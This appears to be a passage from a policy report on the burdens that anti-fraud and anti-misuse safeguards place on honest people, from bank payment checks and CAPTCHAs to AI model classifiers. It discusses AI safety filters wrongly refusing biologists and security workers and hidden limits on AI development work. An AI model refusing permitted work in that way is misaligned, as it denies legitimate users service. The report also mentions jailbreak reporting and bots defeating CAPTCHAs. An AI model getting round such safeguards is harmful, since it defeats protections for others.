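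Javelin, a research firm that serves the payments industry, estimated in 2015 that false declines in the US came to $118 billion a year, about 13 times the $9 billion lost to card fraud. In 2019 Stripe, a payment company that sells software to help shops comply with Europe's strong authentication rule, sponsored a forecast that the rule would cost Europe's online economy €57 billion in its first year.

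Even if Javelin counted the declines correctly, $118 billion is the value of the declined purchases, not the harm. If nine in ten of these shoppers paid with another card or bought the same thing elsewhere, lost sales would be about $12 billion, and at a 10% profit margin the sellers would lose about $1.2 billion in profit. The shoppers lose time, and some are embarrassed at the till or miss a train.

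Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) has more direct, though limited, evidence from Britain. It includes data from a company involved in Open Banking, which lets customers pay a shop straight from their bank account. After one bank began asking customers to use a card reader the first time they paid a merchant this way, the share who completed their payments fell by about ten percentage points. The company has an interest in fewer checks, and the figure covers only one bank. But if most of those customers were honest, the check stopped nearly one in ten of them from completing a payment in order to prevent a much rarer fraud.

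### When the customer pays for the bank's mistake

A bank that bears fraud losses has a reason to prevent them. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, compared how American and British banks treated customers who denied making a cash withdrawal, in work that began with *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993). An American bank had to refund the money unless it could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could generally leave the loss with the customer by saying that their systems were secure, so the customer must be mistaken or lying.

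Anderson found that the British banks spent more on security and still suffered more fraud, even though this arrangement seems to favour them. He attributed this to moral hazard, which is carelessness by people who don't bear the cost of their mistakes. Staff knew that the bank wouldn't take complaints seriously, so they had little reason to look for the faults behind them. This mechanism is plausible, but the two countries differ in many ways, so the comparison can't prove that liability caused the difference.

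The British rule could also lead to a customer being prosecuted as well as losing money. John Munden, a police constable, complained in 1992 about six withdrawals totalling £460. He was prosecuted for attempted fraud and convicted in 1994. He won his appeal in 1996, after the building society refused to let his expert examine its computer systems.

Something similar may now be happening with strong authentication. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers in the EEA in 2024. They bore 38% of card losses, though their share ranged from 12% in some countries to more than 87% in others. The EBA and ECB suggest that providers may be treating every transfer that passed strong authentication as one the customer authorised. If so, authentication protects customers from thieves but also weakens their claim to a refund when a fraudster deceives them.

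### Britain's refunds for bank-transfer scams

Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The rule covers domestic transfers by individuals, charities and very small businesses, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The sender's firm can deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, but it can do neither if the customer's vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves.

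The even split was the biggest change, because a bank that let criminals open accounts had previously paid almost nothing when stolen money arrived in them. Many large banks had refunded their own customers under a voluntary code, but firms outside it returned only 17% of losses in 2023, compared with 68% for members.

Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned Frontier Economics to evaluate the first year. The value of scams fell by about 21% from its 2023 level, or £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%. This pattern is consistent with liability changing behaviour, but it somewhat exaggerates the effect, because firms with unusually high fraud in one year tend to improve in the next by chance.

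The table shows Frontier Economics' estimates of the costs and benefits, with the uncertain items below the first total.

| Item | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Reduction in domestic scams | 73 |
| Firms' extra costs for prevention, claims and compliance | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **17 to 29** |
| Scams that victims report late, if these fell as much as the rest | 18 |
| Growth in international scams, if the policy caused all of it | −39 |
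| **Net benefit with both** | **−4 to 8** |
| Delays and questions for honest payers | no estimate |

Frontier Economics still thinks the true benefit is positive, because scams would probably have grown without the policy, partly through criminals' use of AI. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, objects that the evaluation undercounts romance and investment scams, which victims often take months or years to notice. The international row is another example of displacement, this time by criminals moving to payments abroad, which the rule doesn't cover.

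Customers gained more than the net figures show, because part of their gain came from the banks. They received about £39 million a year in extra refunds and avoided £34 million in losses that nobody would have refunded before. Firms paid about as much in refunds as they had previously, since a higher refund rate applied to fewer scams, but their other costs rose. Firms may eventually recover those extra costs through fees.

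The protection still depends on where someone banks. Firms refunded between 21% and 94% of their customers' scam losses, though differences in record-keeping explain part of that range. One firm rejected 28% of claims by value because the customer hadn't been careful enough, while most large firms rejected less than 1% for that reason. The average refund rate was 65% of all scam losses. The PSR (2026) gives a higher figure, 88% up to March 2026, because it leaves out cases the rule doesn't cover. The PSR plans to consult on changes in December 2026, including ways to make firms apply the rule more consistently.

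The evaluation found no sign that refunds had made people careless, which some critics had feared. This is weak evidence for now, because only 24% of consumers knew the policy existed.

### Payments held for up to four days

Liability gives banks a reason to stop more suspicious payments, some of which will be legitimate. British banks normally have to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, they have been able to take up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the payer and need time to investigate.

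Britain's Financial Conduct Authority explains the limits on payment delays in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). A payment isn't suspicious merely because it is unusual. A bank that delays a payment must tell the customer and refund any interest and charges the delay causes, such as a late fee on a credit card. It doesn't have to cover wider losses, so a customer who misses an investment because the bank held an honest payment bears that loss.

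An analysis can easily overlook such costs. According to the RPC's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), an opinion by the committee that reviews official impact assessments, the government valued the rule's total benefit at £87.7 million. Of this, £86.3 million would go to payment firms, which would have fewer scams to refund, and £1.4 million to customers. The government did not estimate the cost of delays to honest payments, though it acknowledged that small businesses might be affected more than large ones.

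It also estimated that between 2.7 million and 16.4 million payments, presumably per year, would trigger a potential fraud alert. Judging by the evaluation's monthly figure, about 245,000 scams a year still succeed. Most of the alerts must therefore be for honest payments, unless banks stop several times as many scams as succeed.

It is unknown how many of these payments the banks delay. Payment firms gave Frontier Economics no comparable data on holds or false positives. But a modest burden would be enough to cancel the refund policy's estimated net benefit of about £25 million. That would happen if the policy led banks to question five million more honest payments a year and each check cost the payer £5 in time and trouble.

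That burden falls unevenly. One firm told the evaluators that it focuses its checks on customers likely to be scammed, including elderly people with large balances. This targeting is sensible, and some customers are grateful for it, but it means that honest elderly customers have to answer more questions than younger ones. Firms also worried about business customers, whose staff may go unpaid if a bank stops the payroll. Frozen accounts are worse than delayed payments. A consumer organisation described a woman with very limited mobility who relied on online banking and suffered when she couldn't use it.

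### A minute a day from everyone

Small burdens can add up to more than the fraud they prevent. Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley made this argument in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) about advice such as checking web addresses for signs of phishing (fake messages and sites that steal passwords). He argued that people may reasonably ignore such advice because the effort of following it outweighs the benefit to them.

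His arithmetic starts with 180 million American adults online, whose time he valued at twice the minimum wage, or $14.50 an hour.

180 million people × 365 minutes a year × $14.50 per hour ≈ $15.9 billion a year

Herley put direct losses to phishing at roughly $60 million a year. On that estimate, a minute a day spent reading web addresses would cost over 250 times as much as it saved, even if it stopped all phishing.

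The same method can limit how much time users should spend following any piece of advice. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses ten hours clearing it up. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, so advice that takes more than about one second a day to follow takes more time than it can save.

One weakness is that Herley compared the cost of caution with the losses that remained while many people were somewhat careful. If everyone stopped being careful, phishing would probably become more profitable and more common. He should have compared that cost with the losses that caution prevents, which nobody can observe directly.

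The sum also treats a minute lost by everyone as equal to a large loss by a few people if the totals match. Whether that is fair depends on how large the individual losses are. The table compares three ways of spreading a loss of about $242,000, the value of one minute of a million people's time at Herley's rate. It assumes that everyone starts with $40,000 and, as is common in economics, that losing a given share of one's remaining money always hurts equally.

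| People affected | Loss per person | Harm, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $0.24 | 1.00 |
| 100 | $2,417 | 1.03 |
| 10 | $24,167 | 1.53 |

Losses of $2,417 each do barely more total harm than the minutes lost across many people, because these victims still have most of their money. The difference is large only when victims lose much of what they have. Herley's sum is therefore a reasonable guide for a fraud that costs each victim a few hundred dollars, but not for one that takes someone's whole pension. The calculation leaves out fear and shame. In a British survey, 85% of scam victims reported some long-term effect.

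The minutes are also difficult to value, because losing a few seconds on an idle evening may hardly matter, while an interruption during difficult work can set someone back by more than the time it takes.

Herley's method gives a less damning result for Europe's payment rule than for phishing advice. Customers confirmed about 44 billion card payments with two factors in 2024. If each check took five seconds, they spent 62 million hours on them, worth about €0.9 billion at €15 an hour. Card fraud that year came to €1.3 billion. The checks were worth the time if fraud without them would have exceeded €2.2 billion, which is plausible because the fraud rate is much higher on payments without them. At 20 seconds per check, the threshold would be about €5 billion. Whether the rule is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on exempting safe payments.

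### What CAPTCHAs take from honest visitors

CAPTCHAs take each visitor a few seconds. For *Dazed & Confused* (2023), Andrew Searles and two colleagues at the University of California, Irvine spent 13 months measuring this delay as more than 3,600 people dealt with Google's reCAPTCHA v2 while creating university accounts or recovering passwords. These people had a real task to finish, were unpaid, and did not know they were being timed.

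Ticking the "I'm not a robot" box took just under two seconds on average, while choosing the right pictures, such as all those with a bus, took just over ten. The researchers multiplied solving times by an estimate of how many reCAPTCHAs people had solved worldwide, and concluded that people had spent 819 million hours on them over 13 years, worth at least $6.1 billion in wages.

The solving times are much more reliable than the total. The dollar figure is based on about $7.45 an hour, close to the US federal minimum wage, and would nearly double at Herley's rate. The total hours depend even more on the mix of puzzles. At the measured speeds, people could solve about 290 billion picture puzzles or tick about 1.6 trillion boxes in 819 million hours, and one university's records can't show how many of each have been solved worldwide. The users were also mostly students and staff, who are probably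 faster than the average visitor.

An average of ten seconds doesn't reflect the burden on people who can't see the pictures. Websites often offer blind users an audio version, in which they type the words or digits they hear through noise. Jeffrey Bigham and Anna Cavender (2009) asked 89 blind people to try ten popular audio CAPTCHAs, and the participants succeeded only 43% of the time. People who are both deaf and blind can't use the audio version either, and may have to ask for help or give up. If the puzzle controls access to a public service, shutting these people out is an exclusion error that allowing more time won't fix.

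The puzzles now do a poor job of keeping software out, which might otherwise have justified some of the burden on users. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), researchers at ETH Zurich trained an image-recognition model that solved every picture challenge it faced, compared with about 70% for earlier systems. They also found that reCAPTCHA gave people about as many challenges as it gave their bot, and that it relied heavily on cookies and browsing history to judge who was human. AI models have improved a great deal since then. Even before these advances, anyone could pay workers in poor countries about a dollar to solve a thousand CAPTCHAs.

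When software solves a puzzle more reliably than people do, the puzzle can block honest visitors more often than bots. If bots fail 5% of the time and honest visitors fail or give up 10% of the time, Anderljung and Hazell's targetedness ratio starts at 0.5, meaning that honest visitors are blocked at twice the rate of bots. The puzzle still stops crude bots whose owners won't bother to add a solver. A site can spare most visitors the puzzle by relying on browsing history instead, but people who block cookies or use privacy tools look more suspicious and get more puzzles.

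### Charging senders in computing time

A website or mail server can also require work from the visitor's computer instead of the visitor. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making the sender's computer solve a puzzle for each email. This method, called proof-of-work, takes almost no computing time for one email but a great deal for a million advertisements.

In a common version, the computer has to find a number that, when combined with the message and run through a scrambling function called a hash, gives a result that begins with a set number of zeros. No shortcut is known, so the computer tries one number after another. If the result must begin with n binary zeros, this takes 2ⁿ tries on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The recipient can check the answer with a single try.

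In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be, first to make spam unprofitable and then to limit what spammers could send from hijacked computers. Round numbers, which are not from the paper, illustrate both calculations.

Suppose that a computer costs $2 a day to run and that a spammer earns a tenth of a cent per message. The spammer has to send 2,000 messages a day to break even, or one every 43 seconds, so a puzzle that takes longer than that for each message makes the business unprofitable. But a charity with 10,000 subscribers would then need five days of computing to send one newsletter.

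Spammers who hijack computers don't pay for them, so the puzzle can only limit how many messages they send. With a million hijacked machines and a 43-second puzzle, they could still send two billion messages a day. To cut this to 100 million, the puzzle would have to take over 14 minutes, which would also limit each legitimate user's computer to 100 messages a day. A busy office that sends 300 a day would need three machines, and an old laptop might send only 20.

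Laurie and Clayton compared the puzzle difficulty they had calculated with real sending records from a large internet provider. They found that significant numbers of legitimate senders could not have kept sending as much email as they did. The total work a sender must do depends on how many messages they send, whether or not the recipients want them, and some honest people send a lot of email.

As a solution, Debin Liu and Jean Camp proposed in *Proof of Work Can Work* (2006) giving easy puzzles to senders with a good record and hard ones to unknown or suspicious senders. An established charity would then get easy puzzles, but a new one would get hard puzzles at first because it has no record.

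### Puzzles against AI scrapers

Proof-of-work has returned as a defence against scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, often to train AI models. Heavy scraping can slow down or crash a small site, and its owner pays for the extra traffic. In January 2025 the programmer Xe Iaso released Anubis, a free tool that makes a visitor's browser solve a hash puzzle before it shows the page. Many open-source projects soon adopted it.

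The GNOME project, which develops desktop software, reported that over two and a half hours in March 2025, only 3% of about 81,000 requests passed the puzzle. Most of the rest probably came from bots, though some may have come from people who gave up or had blocked the scripts that the puzzle needs. Legitimate visitors usually waited a few seconds, but some on phones reported waits of up to two minutes.

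Anubis seems to have worked because many scrapers didn't run the necessary code at all. Its puzzles take too little computation to explain this success. In August 2025 the security researcher Tavis Ormandy calculated that one ordinary server could solve a puzzle for every known Anubis site, about 11,500 of them, in roughly six minutes. That same month, Codeberg, a non-profit site that hosts software projects, said that AI scrapers had learned to solve the puzzles.

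Making the puzzles harder also burdens legitimate readers, which is the problem Laurie and Clayton identified. If a processor costs five cents an hour to rent, a one-second puzzle on every page adds about $14 to the cost of copying a million pages. Raising that to about $1,400 would require a 100-second puzzle on each page, and few readers would wait that long. A scraper can also reuse one solution for many pages unless the site limits how many each solution unlocks.

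Scrapers request more pages than human readers do, so a site can let everyone read the first 50 pages freely and set puzzles only after that. This spares nearly all human readers, but it works badly against scrapers that spread their requests over thousands of internet addresses. It can also impose puzzles on honest people who share an address, such as students on a university network. These readers, who may never have used an AI model, then have to wait because someone else is collecting data to train one.

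## What the cases share and where they differ

Defences against AI misuse can burden honest people with anything from a ten-second puzzle to a three-week gap in benefit payments. These burdens fall on different people, who have different ways to escape them. The table compares the seven groups of cases. "Threshold" here means the point at which a safeguard treats someone as suspect, such as a classifier's cut-off or the list of documents an ID check accepts.

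| Case | Kind of cost | Who pays | Spread or concentrated | Who sets the threshold | Can the payer leave or appeal? | How well measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on frontier models | Worse answers, refusals, some charges | Biologists most, then programmers | Concentrated | Developer, sometimes under government pressure | Can leave and report errors | Rates but no totals |
| Blocked security work | Lost time, cost of applying | Defenders, especially small firms | Concentrated | Developer, with government for the top tier | Can switch to open-weight models; weak appeals | Small tests and individual accounts |
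| Identity, age and nationality checks | Lost privacy, lost accounts | People without accepted documents, some foreigners | Slight for most, severe for a few | Developers and governments | Can leave; appeals often unexplained | Mostly complaints |
| Watermarks, labels and detectors | Lost trust, accusations, record-keeping | Open users of AI, students | Both | Lawmakers, schools, platforms | Students can appeal but rarely leave | Error rates well, harm poorly |
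| Benefit-fraud checks | Lost or late payments | Poor claimants | Concentrated | Government agencies | Can't leave; slow appeals | Best, with a randomised trial |
| Payment checks | Delays, failed payments | All payers, elderly people more | Mostly spread | Banks, within regulators' rules | Can change bank and complain | Fraud well, false alarms poorly |
| CAPTCHAs and other puzzles | Seconds of time | All visitors, blind people most | Spread, severe for a few | Website owner | Can usually leave, rarely appeal | Solving times well, totals poorly |

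### Who looks like a misuser

AI classifiers mostly burden people whose work resembles misuse, such as biologists and security workers. AI-text detectors similarly burden people whose writing resembles a chatbot's.

Checks that ignore what people do also burden users who don't resemble misusers. A family in Jharkhand lost grain because its ration card had no Aadhaar number, though the family didn't resemble a dishonest dealer. The June export order cut off every user of Fable 5, and a CAPTCHA delays every visitor.

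A broader rule that fits more of the cases is that the worst burdens fall on honest people who can't supply the evidence a safeguard accepts. An ID check requires a passport, a visual puzzle requires sight, and a content filter requires a harmless-looking request, which a virologist often can't write. A developer can apply this rule before a launch by listing the honest reasons someone might lack the evidence.

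### Who pays for a wrong threshold

The people who set a threshold rarely suffer from its errors. When EDD's managers suspended 600,000 legitimate claims, the claimants went without income. When a university trusts a faulty detector, a wrongly accused student may miss out on a graduate job.

Banks are the clearest counterexample. In the US they bear most of the loss from unauthorised transfers that customers report promptly, as they do with card fraud. Florêncio and Herley (2010) note in *Where Do Security Policies Come From?* that banks therefore have the most to lose from a break-in, although they also choose their own security rules. British payment firms now also refund most scam victims.

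AI developers differ in part from the other cases. A threshold can let misuse through or stop honest people, and few organisations bear the full consequences of both errors. A bank that refunds fraud victims has a reason to stop too many payments. An AI developer loses customers when its filter is too strict, but outsiders would bear most of the harm from a pathogen. The developer therefore has a financial incentive to stop too few dangerous requests, unless it expects a government or court to punish it.

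### Who has somewhere else to go

People determined to misuse AI often have alternatives that ordinary users lack or won't look for. A criminal can download an open-weight model without a compliance department's approval, buy a stolen identity, or pay a service to solve CAPTCHAs.

But honest users sometimes have good alternatives too. Hugging Face switched models during an emergency, and many people looked for ways around age checks on pornography sites. And some misusers don't find a way around the defences. Identity checks on American unemployment claims sharply reduced payments to suspicious debit cards, and in biology Anthropic thinks a misuser would have no equal substitute for Fable 5.

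A developer has to check whether people can already get each dangerous ability elsewhere. After the export order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. One of its four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The others are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. The Amazon researchers' technique would score low on the first criterion, but Anthropic blocked it.

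### Whether complaints move the threshold

Thresholds often improve quickly when the people they harm can complain or leave. Anthropic abandoned its hidden limits on AI development work within about two days of launching Fable 5. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." Californians whose benefits stopped could in practice do neither, and many waited weeks.

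Even the quick reversal had a drawback for the researchers who had demanded it. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be more robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Making the limits visible therefore led to more false alarms, at least for a while, and did not loosen the limits.

In other cases complaints failed, or something else changed the threshold. Programmers could complain about Fable 5 and leave, but its cybersecurity classifier still became stricter in June because the government could keep the whole product off the market. Students can't easily change university, but Vanderbilt switched off its detector after working out how many of them it might wrongly flag. Bank of America paid for its faulty filter because regulators fined it, not because customers left.

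Complaints about missed misuse also get faster treatment than complaints about false positives. Anthropic said in June that it was creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Users who think a filter has wrongly blocked them can click a thumbs-down button, send feedback from Claude Code or, for API requests, fill in an appeal form, according to the company's post in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. The difference in urgency makes sense when a jailbreak could help someone attack a power grid, but it also means the developer learns about false positives more slowly than about missed misuse.

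### When a hardship sorts people well

Some safeguards work partly by being a nuisance, in the hope that misusers will give up. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, by the economists Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), explains when this can succeed in welfare programmes. A government that wants to help people in need but can't observe need directly may do better by imposing an ordeal, a hardship that benefits nobody in itself, if the hardship drives away people who need the help less.

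In one example, a payment would give one applicant 100 units of wellbeing and another only 10. If applying involves an ordeal that lowers wellbeing by 11 units, the second applicant gives up, while the first still gains 89. The first has lost 11 units to the ordeal and the second has lost a payment worth 10, so the ordeal is worthwhile only if the money saved does more than 21 units of good elsewhere.

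The ordeal costs both applicants the same here, and works because their benefits differ. If both would gain 100, it would have to cost the unwanted applicant more than 100 and the wanted one less. In general, it separates them when

wanted applicant's cost < wanted applicant's benefit

unwanted applicant's cost > unwanted applicant's benefit

Nichols and Zeckhauser conclude that restrictions must burden impostors substantially more than the people a programme is meant to help. Their example is a programme that pays for medical care only in hospital. Most seriously ill people want to be in hospital, while someone with little need would hate it. But the same rule kept a girl with viral encephalitis in hospital when she wanted to go home, until President Reagan had it waived for her.

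The theory is less favourable to AI safeguards than to welfare, because misusers often gain more from access than honest users do. Suppose a check costs anyone $50 in time and trouble. A student who would get $40 of value from the model gives up, but a fraudster who expects to make $2,000 goes ahead. To deter only the fraudster, the check would have to cost them more than $2,000 and the student less than $40.

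### What happened in Indonesia and the United States

*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2014) tested the idea in 400 Indonesian villages with a programme that paid poor families about $130 a year for six years. In randomly chosen villages, people had to travel to a registration site and queue to apply. In the others, officials visited likely candidates at home and enrolled those who qualified. Both groups faced the same eligibility test, based on about 30 easily observed facts such as the type of roof and whether the family owned a motorbike.

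Requiring people to apply directed the money to poorer people. Recipients in the application villages consumed 21% less per person than recipients elsewhere. The poorest households were twice as likely to get the benefit as under home visits, although only about 60% of them applied. The researchers estimate that, for the same budget, the application system reduced the poverty gap (how far people fall below the poverty line) by 29% to 41% more.

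The researchers also varied the distance to the registration site, and a longer journey reduced applications without improving the mix of applicants. They argue that richer households stayed away mainly because they expected to fail the asset test. The full benefit was worth about $780. A poor household with a 40% chance of passing could expect $312 on average, while a richer one with, say, a 1% chance could expect only about $8. A trip that costs $10 in lost time would deter the richer household, but only because a fairly reliable test comes after it.

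American evidence points the other way. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) studied what happened when the Social Security Administration closed local offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. The offices didn't decide who was disabled, so a closure made applying harder without changing the medical test. The study compared areas that lost an office with areas that would lose one several years later.

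After the closures, applications fell by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits by 16%. If the hassle had mainly put off people who didn't qualify, awards would have fallen by less than applications. The closures particularly discouraged people with little education, low earnings and moderately severe conditions. By the government's own standard for who deserves an award, the social costs of the closures were 5.4 times their benefits, but the benefits exceed the costs if only the most severely disabled people count as deserving.

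Longer journeys explained 4% of the fall in applications, crowding at the remaining offices explained 54%, and other difficulties of switching offices explained the rest. Deshpande and Li point out that Nichols and Zeckhauser's result reverses when an ordeal is harder for the people a programme is most meant to help, as a complicated form may be for someone with little schooling.

An ordeal can also deter the intended people more than others and still not be worth having. Unrath (2024) studied the regular eligibility reports that California requires from people on food aid. The reports deterred better-off recipients more than poorer ones, but most households that dropped out were eligible both before and after they left. Unrath concludes that the state should ask for fewer reports because they are expensive to administer.

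### Waiting times, ID checks and fees

In cybersecurity, waiting does badly on Nichols and Zeckhauser's test because a two-day wait burdens defenders more than attackers. An attacker can choose when to attack and apply for access weeks ahead, but a hospital with an intruder in its network can't choose when it needs help. British banks' power to hold suspicious payments does better because scammers often depend on speed. A four-day hold can cost the scammer the whole sum, while most honest payers lose only some time.

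Most people with a passport give up little more than a few minutes and some privacy to pass an ID check, while a criminal who has to use their own name risks a prison sentence. The check therefore burdens criminals far more than honest users, but only if criminals can't cheaply get someone else's document. An honest person without an accepted ID can't pass the check, however hard they try.

The Indonesian result suggests why checks on a person's work may deter misusers better than checks on identity alone. Suppose an impostor would gain $2,000 from looser safeguards but has a 1% chance of passing a review of employers, certificates and past work. The expected gain is $20, so a $25 application cost would deter them. If the check only confirms a name, a first-time criminal with a valid passport expects to pass, and the $25 would not deter them. The stricter review also shuts out more honest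 people, such as independent researchers without an employer.

Eyal and Herlitz limit the term "ordeal" to non-financial burdens, so it doesn't cover fees. Such burdens are pure waste, whereas a provider can spend a fee on something useful. A fee works best when misusers have to pay it repeatedly. If a service charges $5 to open an account and bans each spam account after a day, a spammer needs $1,825 a year to keep one account running, while an honest user pays $5 once. A spammer who uses stolen card details passes the fee on to someone else.

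Anthropic's charge for some blocked requests also costs repeat offenders more. At ten cents per request, an attacker who needs 10,000 attempts pays $1,000, and an honest user blocked 20 times pays $2. But $1,000 wouldn't deter a government weapons programme, and even small fees can matter to a student in a poor country. Distributional weights can account for the burden on the student but not for the failure to deter the weapons programme.

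### Password rules at 75 websites

Organisations also differ in how much hardship they impose for similar risks. Florêncio and Herley compared the password rules of 75 American websites, including shops, banks, universities and government agencies. They measured the weakest password each site would accept in bits, using the formula

strength = minimum length × log₂(number of possible characters)

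A six-digit code has a million possibilities, or 6 × log₂(10) = 19.9 bits. An eight-character code that must include capitals, lowercase letters and digits has 47.6 bits.

The study found no relationship between a site's size or value as a target and the strictness of its rules. If sites chose their rules according to risk, the largest and most valuable targets should have been strictest. Fidelity, which managed $1.4 trillion, accepted a six-digit code. Phishers targeted PayPal most, but its minimum was only 26.6 bits. The median minimum was 19.9 bits for commercial sites and 47.6 for government ones.

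Whether users could go elsewhere did predict how strict the password rules were. The median was 19.9 bits at sites where people had a choice when they opened an account and 41.5 bits where they didn't. Sites that carried advertising or paid to attract visitors also tended to have looser rules. A shop loses sales when it annoys its customers, but a student who forgets a university password has to reset it.

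Weak passwords can be safe enough if the site limits guesses and protects its password file. If a site allows three wrong guesses a day, an attacker could test only about 11% of six-digit codes in 100 years. Long passwords mainly help when a thief steals the site's file of scrambled passwords and can test guesses without limit. Florêncio and Herley argue that strict rules therefore shift some of the burden of a poorly protected file onto users. The games company RockYou shifted the burden this way when it began requiring longer, more complicated passwords after an attacker stole 32 million that it had stored unscrambled. The new rules would not have protected anyone in that theft.

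The study can't prove that competition caused the looser rules. Universities and agencies may have copied one another or followed the same official guidelines. There were also exceptions. The government's jobs site had one of the strictest rules, even though the researchers counted its users as having a choice. They counted Fidelity's customers as having no choice, because those customers already had a relationship with the firm when they set a password.

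The main finding held up when *A Second Look at Password Composition Policies in the Wild* (Mayer, Kirchner and Volkamer, 2017) rechecked 70 of the original sites and added 67 German ones. User choice was the only feature that predicted looser rules in the original sample and both new samples. The finding about size has held up less well, since *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale* reports that the highest-ranked sites now have stronger rules than lower-ranked ones.

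Competition doesn't guarantee sensible rules either. In *Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices*, Lee, Sjöberg and Narayanan looked at 120 of the most popular sites and found that 45% required particular types of character, which adds little security, and 75% didn't block the most common passwords.

### Do AI providers fit the pattern?

AI providers compete for users, so the password study suggests that they should avoid needless friction. Some of Anthropic's actions fit this. It cut false alarms on everyday health questions within two months and offered large companies a way to keep control of their data, while professional biologists waited longer. But Anthropic sees the greatest danger in professional biology, so the order of these changes doesn't show whether competition or risk mattered more.

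The strict launch of Fable 5 fits less well, because Anthropic chose a larger safety margin than ever before for a product that customers could abandon. One possible reason is that customers had less choice than it seems, since those who needed the strongest model could not easily switch if its closest rivals blocked the same work. Anthropic may also have cared more about a disaster, or about the government's reaction, than about losing some sales.

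Competition also protects some users much better than others. Ten thousand biologists who each pay $20 a month bring in $2.4 million a year, as much as a company that buys 10,000 subscriptions at that price. But the company's purchasing manager can threaten to cancel every subscription at once, while the biologists leave one at a time. People without an accepted ID have even less influence, because a provider may never learn why they left.

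The password comparison fails most clearly over who bears the harm when a rule is too loose. Fidelity promised to reimburse customers for unauthorised withdrawals, so it had good reason to make sure its six-digit codes were safe enough. No AI company could reimburse the victims of a pandemic. Competition can therefore push a developer to remove pointless friction, but also to weaken a safeguard that protects people who aren't its customers.

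## How to count these costs in a cost-benefit analysis

A cost-benefit analysis adds up everyone's gains and losses in money terms, so it can include people whom a developer's sales figures leave out. But in its usual form, it does not take into account who bears the losses.

### The standard test

The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed versions of the usual test in 1939. A policy passes if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off. They don't have to pay the compensation. In practice, total gains must exceed total losses.

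Almost no safeguard could pass a stricter test requiring that nobody loses. Supporters of the Kaldor-Hicks test add that people who lose from one policy will often gain from the next, and that governments can help the poor more cheaply through taxes and benefits than by adjusting every rule.

Neither argument for ignoring who bears the costs works well for AI safeguards. The same people tend to lose each time, since a virologist can run into a biology filter at every major developer and someone without a passport can fail one identity check after another. Governments can't compensate them through the tax system either, because tax offices don't know whom a filter has blocked.

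The test also treats money that moves from one person to another as a transfer, so the loss and the gain cancel out. If an agency wrongly denies someone $300, the claimant loses $300, whoever funds the benefit saves $300, and the analysis counts only the wasted time and other side effects. This method would leave out most of what eligible Californians lose when they are wrongly denied unemployment benefits. In 2019 the Trump administration proposed tighter rules for food aid, and its analysis recorded billions of dollars in lost benefits only as a transfer to the government. The Washington research group Equitable Growth (2023) criticised this approach.

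### Giving a poorer person's dollar more weight

A distributional weight corrects for the fact that losing a dollar usually hurts a poor person more than a rich one. The most common formula is

w = (average income ÷ group's income)^e

where e measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If e is zero, every weight is 1 and the result is the standard test. If e is 1, a dollar lost by someone on half the average income counts as two.

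| Group's income, compared with the average | Weight if e = 1 | Weight if e = 1.4 | Weight if e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 4 | 7.0 | 16 |
| Half | 2 | 2.6 | 4 |
| The same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Five times | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The US government briefly endorsed this method. *Circular A-4* (2023), guidance on regulatory analysis from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), let agencies use weights with an e of 1.4. It used median incomes so that a few very rich people wouldn't distort the comparison. Agencies that used weights had to apply them to both benefits and costs, and publish the conventional total too. The circular also noted that the conventional method itself uses weights, since it counts everyone's dollar equally.

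Critics doubted that a formula could settle a question of fairness. In *Distributional Weights Should Be Dropped from the Draft Circular A-4*, the GW Regulatory Studies Center argued that weights hide a value judgement in the numbers and make officials think their decision is scientific. *Distributional Weighting and Welfare/Equity Tradeoffs* (2023) partly answers this by separating two reasons for using weights. One is that a dollar benefits a poor person more, which researchers can try to measure. The other is a preference for a more equal society, which the paper says analysts should leave out of the weights.

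*Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) discusses the modelling and data that a distributional analysis requires. For AI safeguards, the data barely exist. Developers publish few false-positive rates by occupation, let alone by income.

### Official practice now

The US government finalised its revised Circular A-4 in November 2023 and rescinded it 15 months later, in February 2025 (Dudley, 2025, *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*). The 2003 version came back into force. It asks agencies to describe separately who gains and who loses, but doesn't give them a set of weights. In April 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) did the same to the companion guidance on federal programmes, restoring the 1992 version. The Office of Management and Budget's list of memoranda, updated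 to June 2026, shows no later replacement for Circular A-4.

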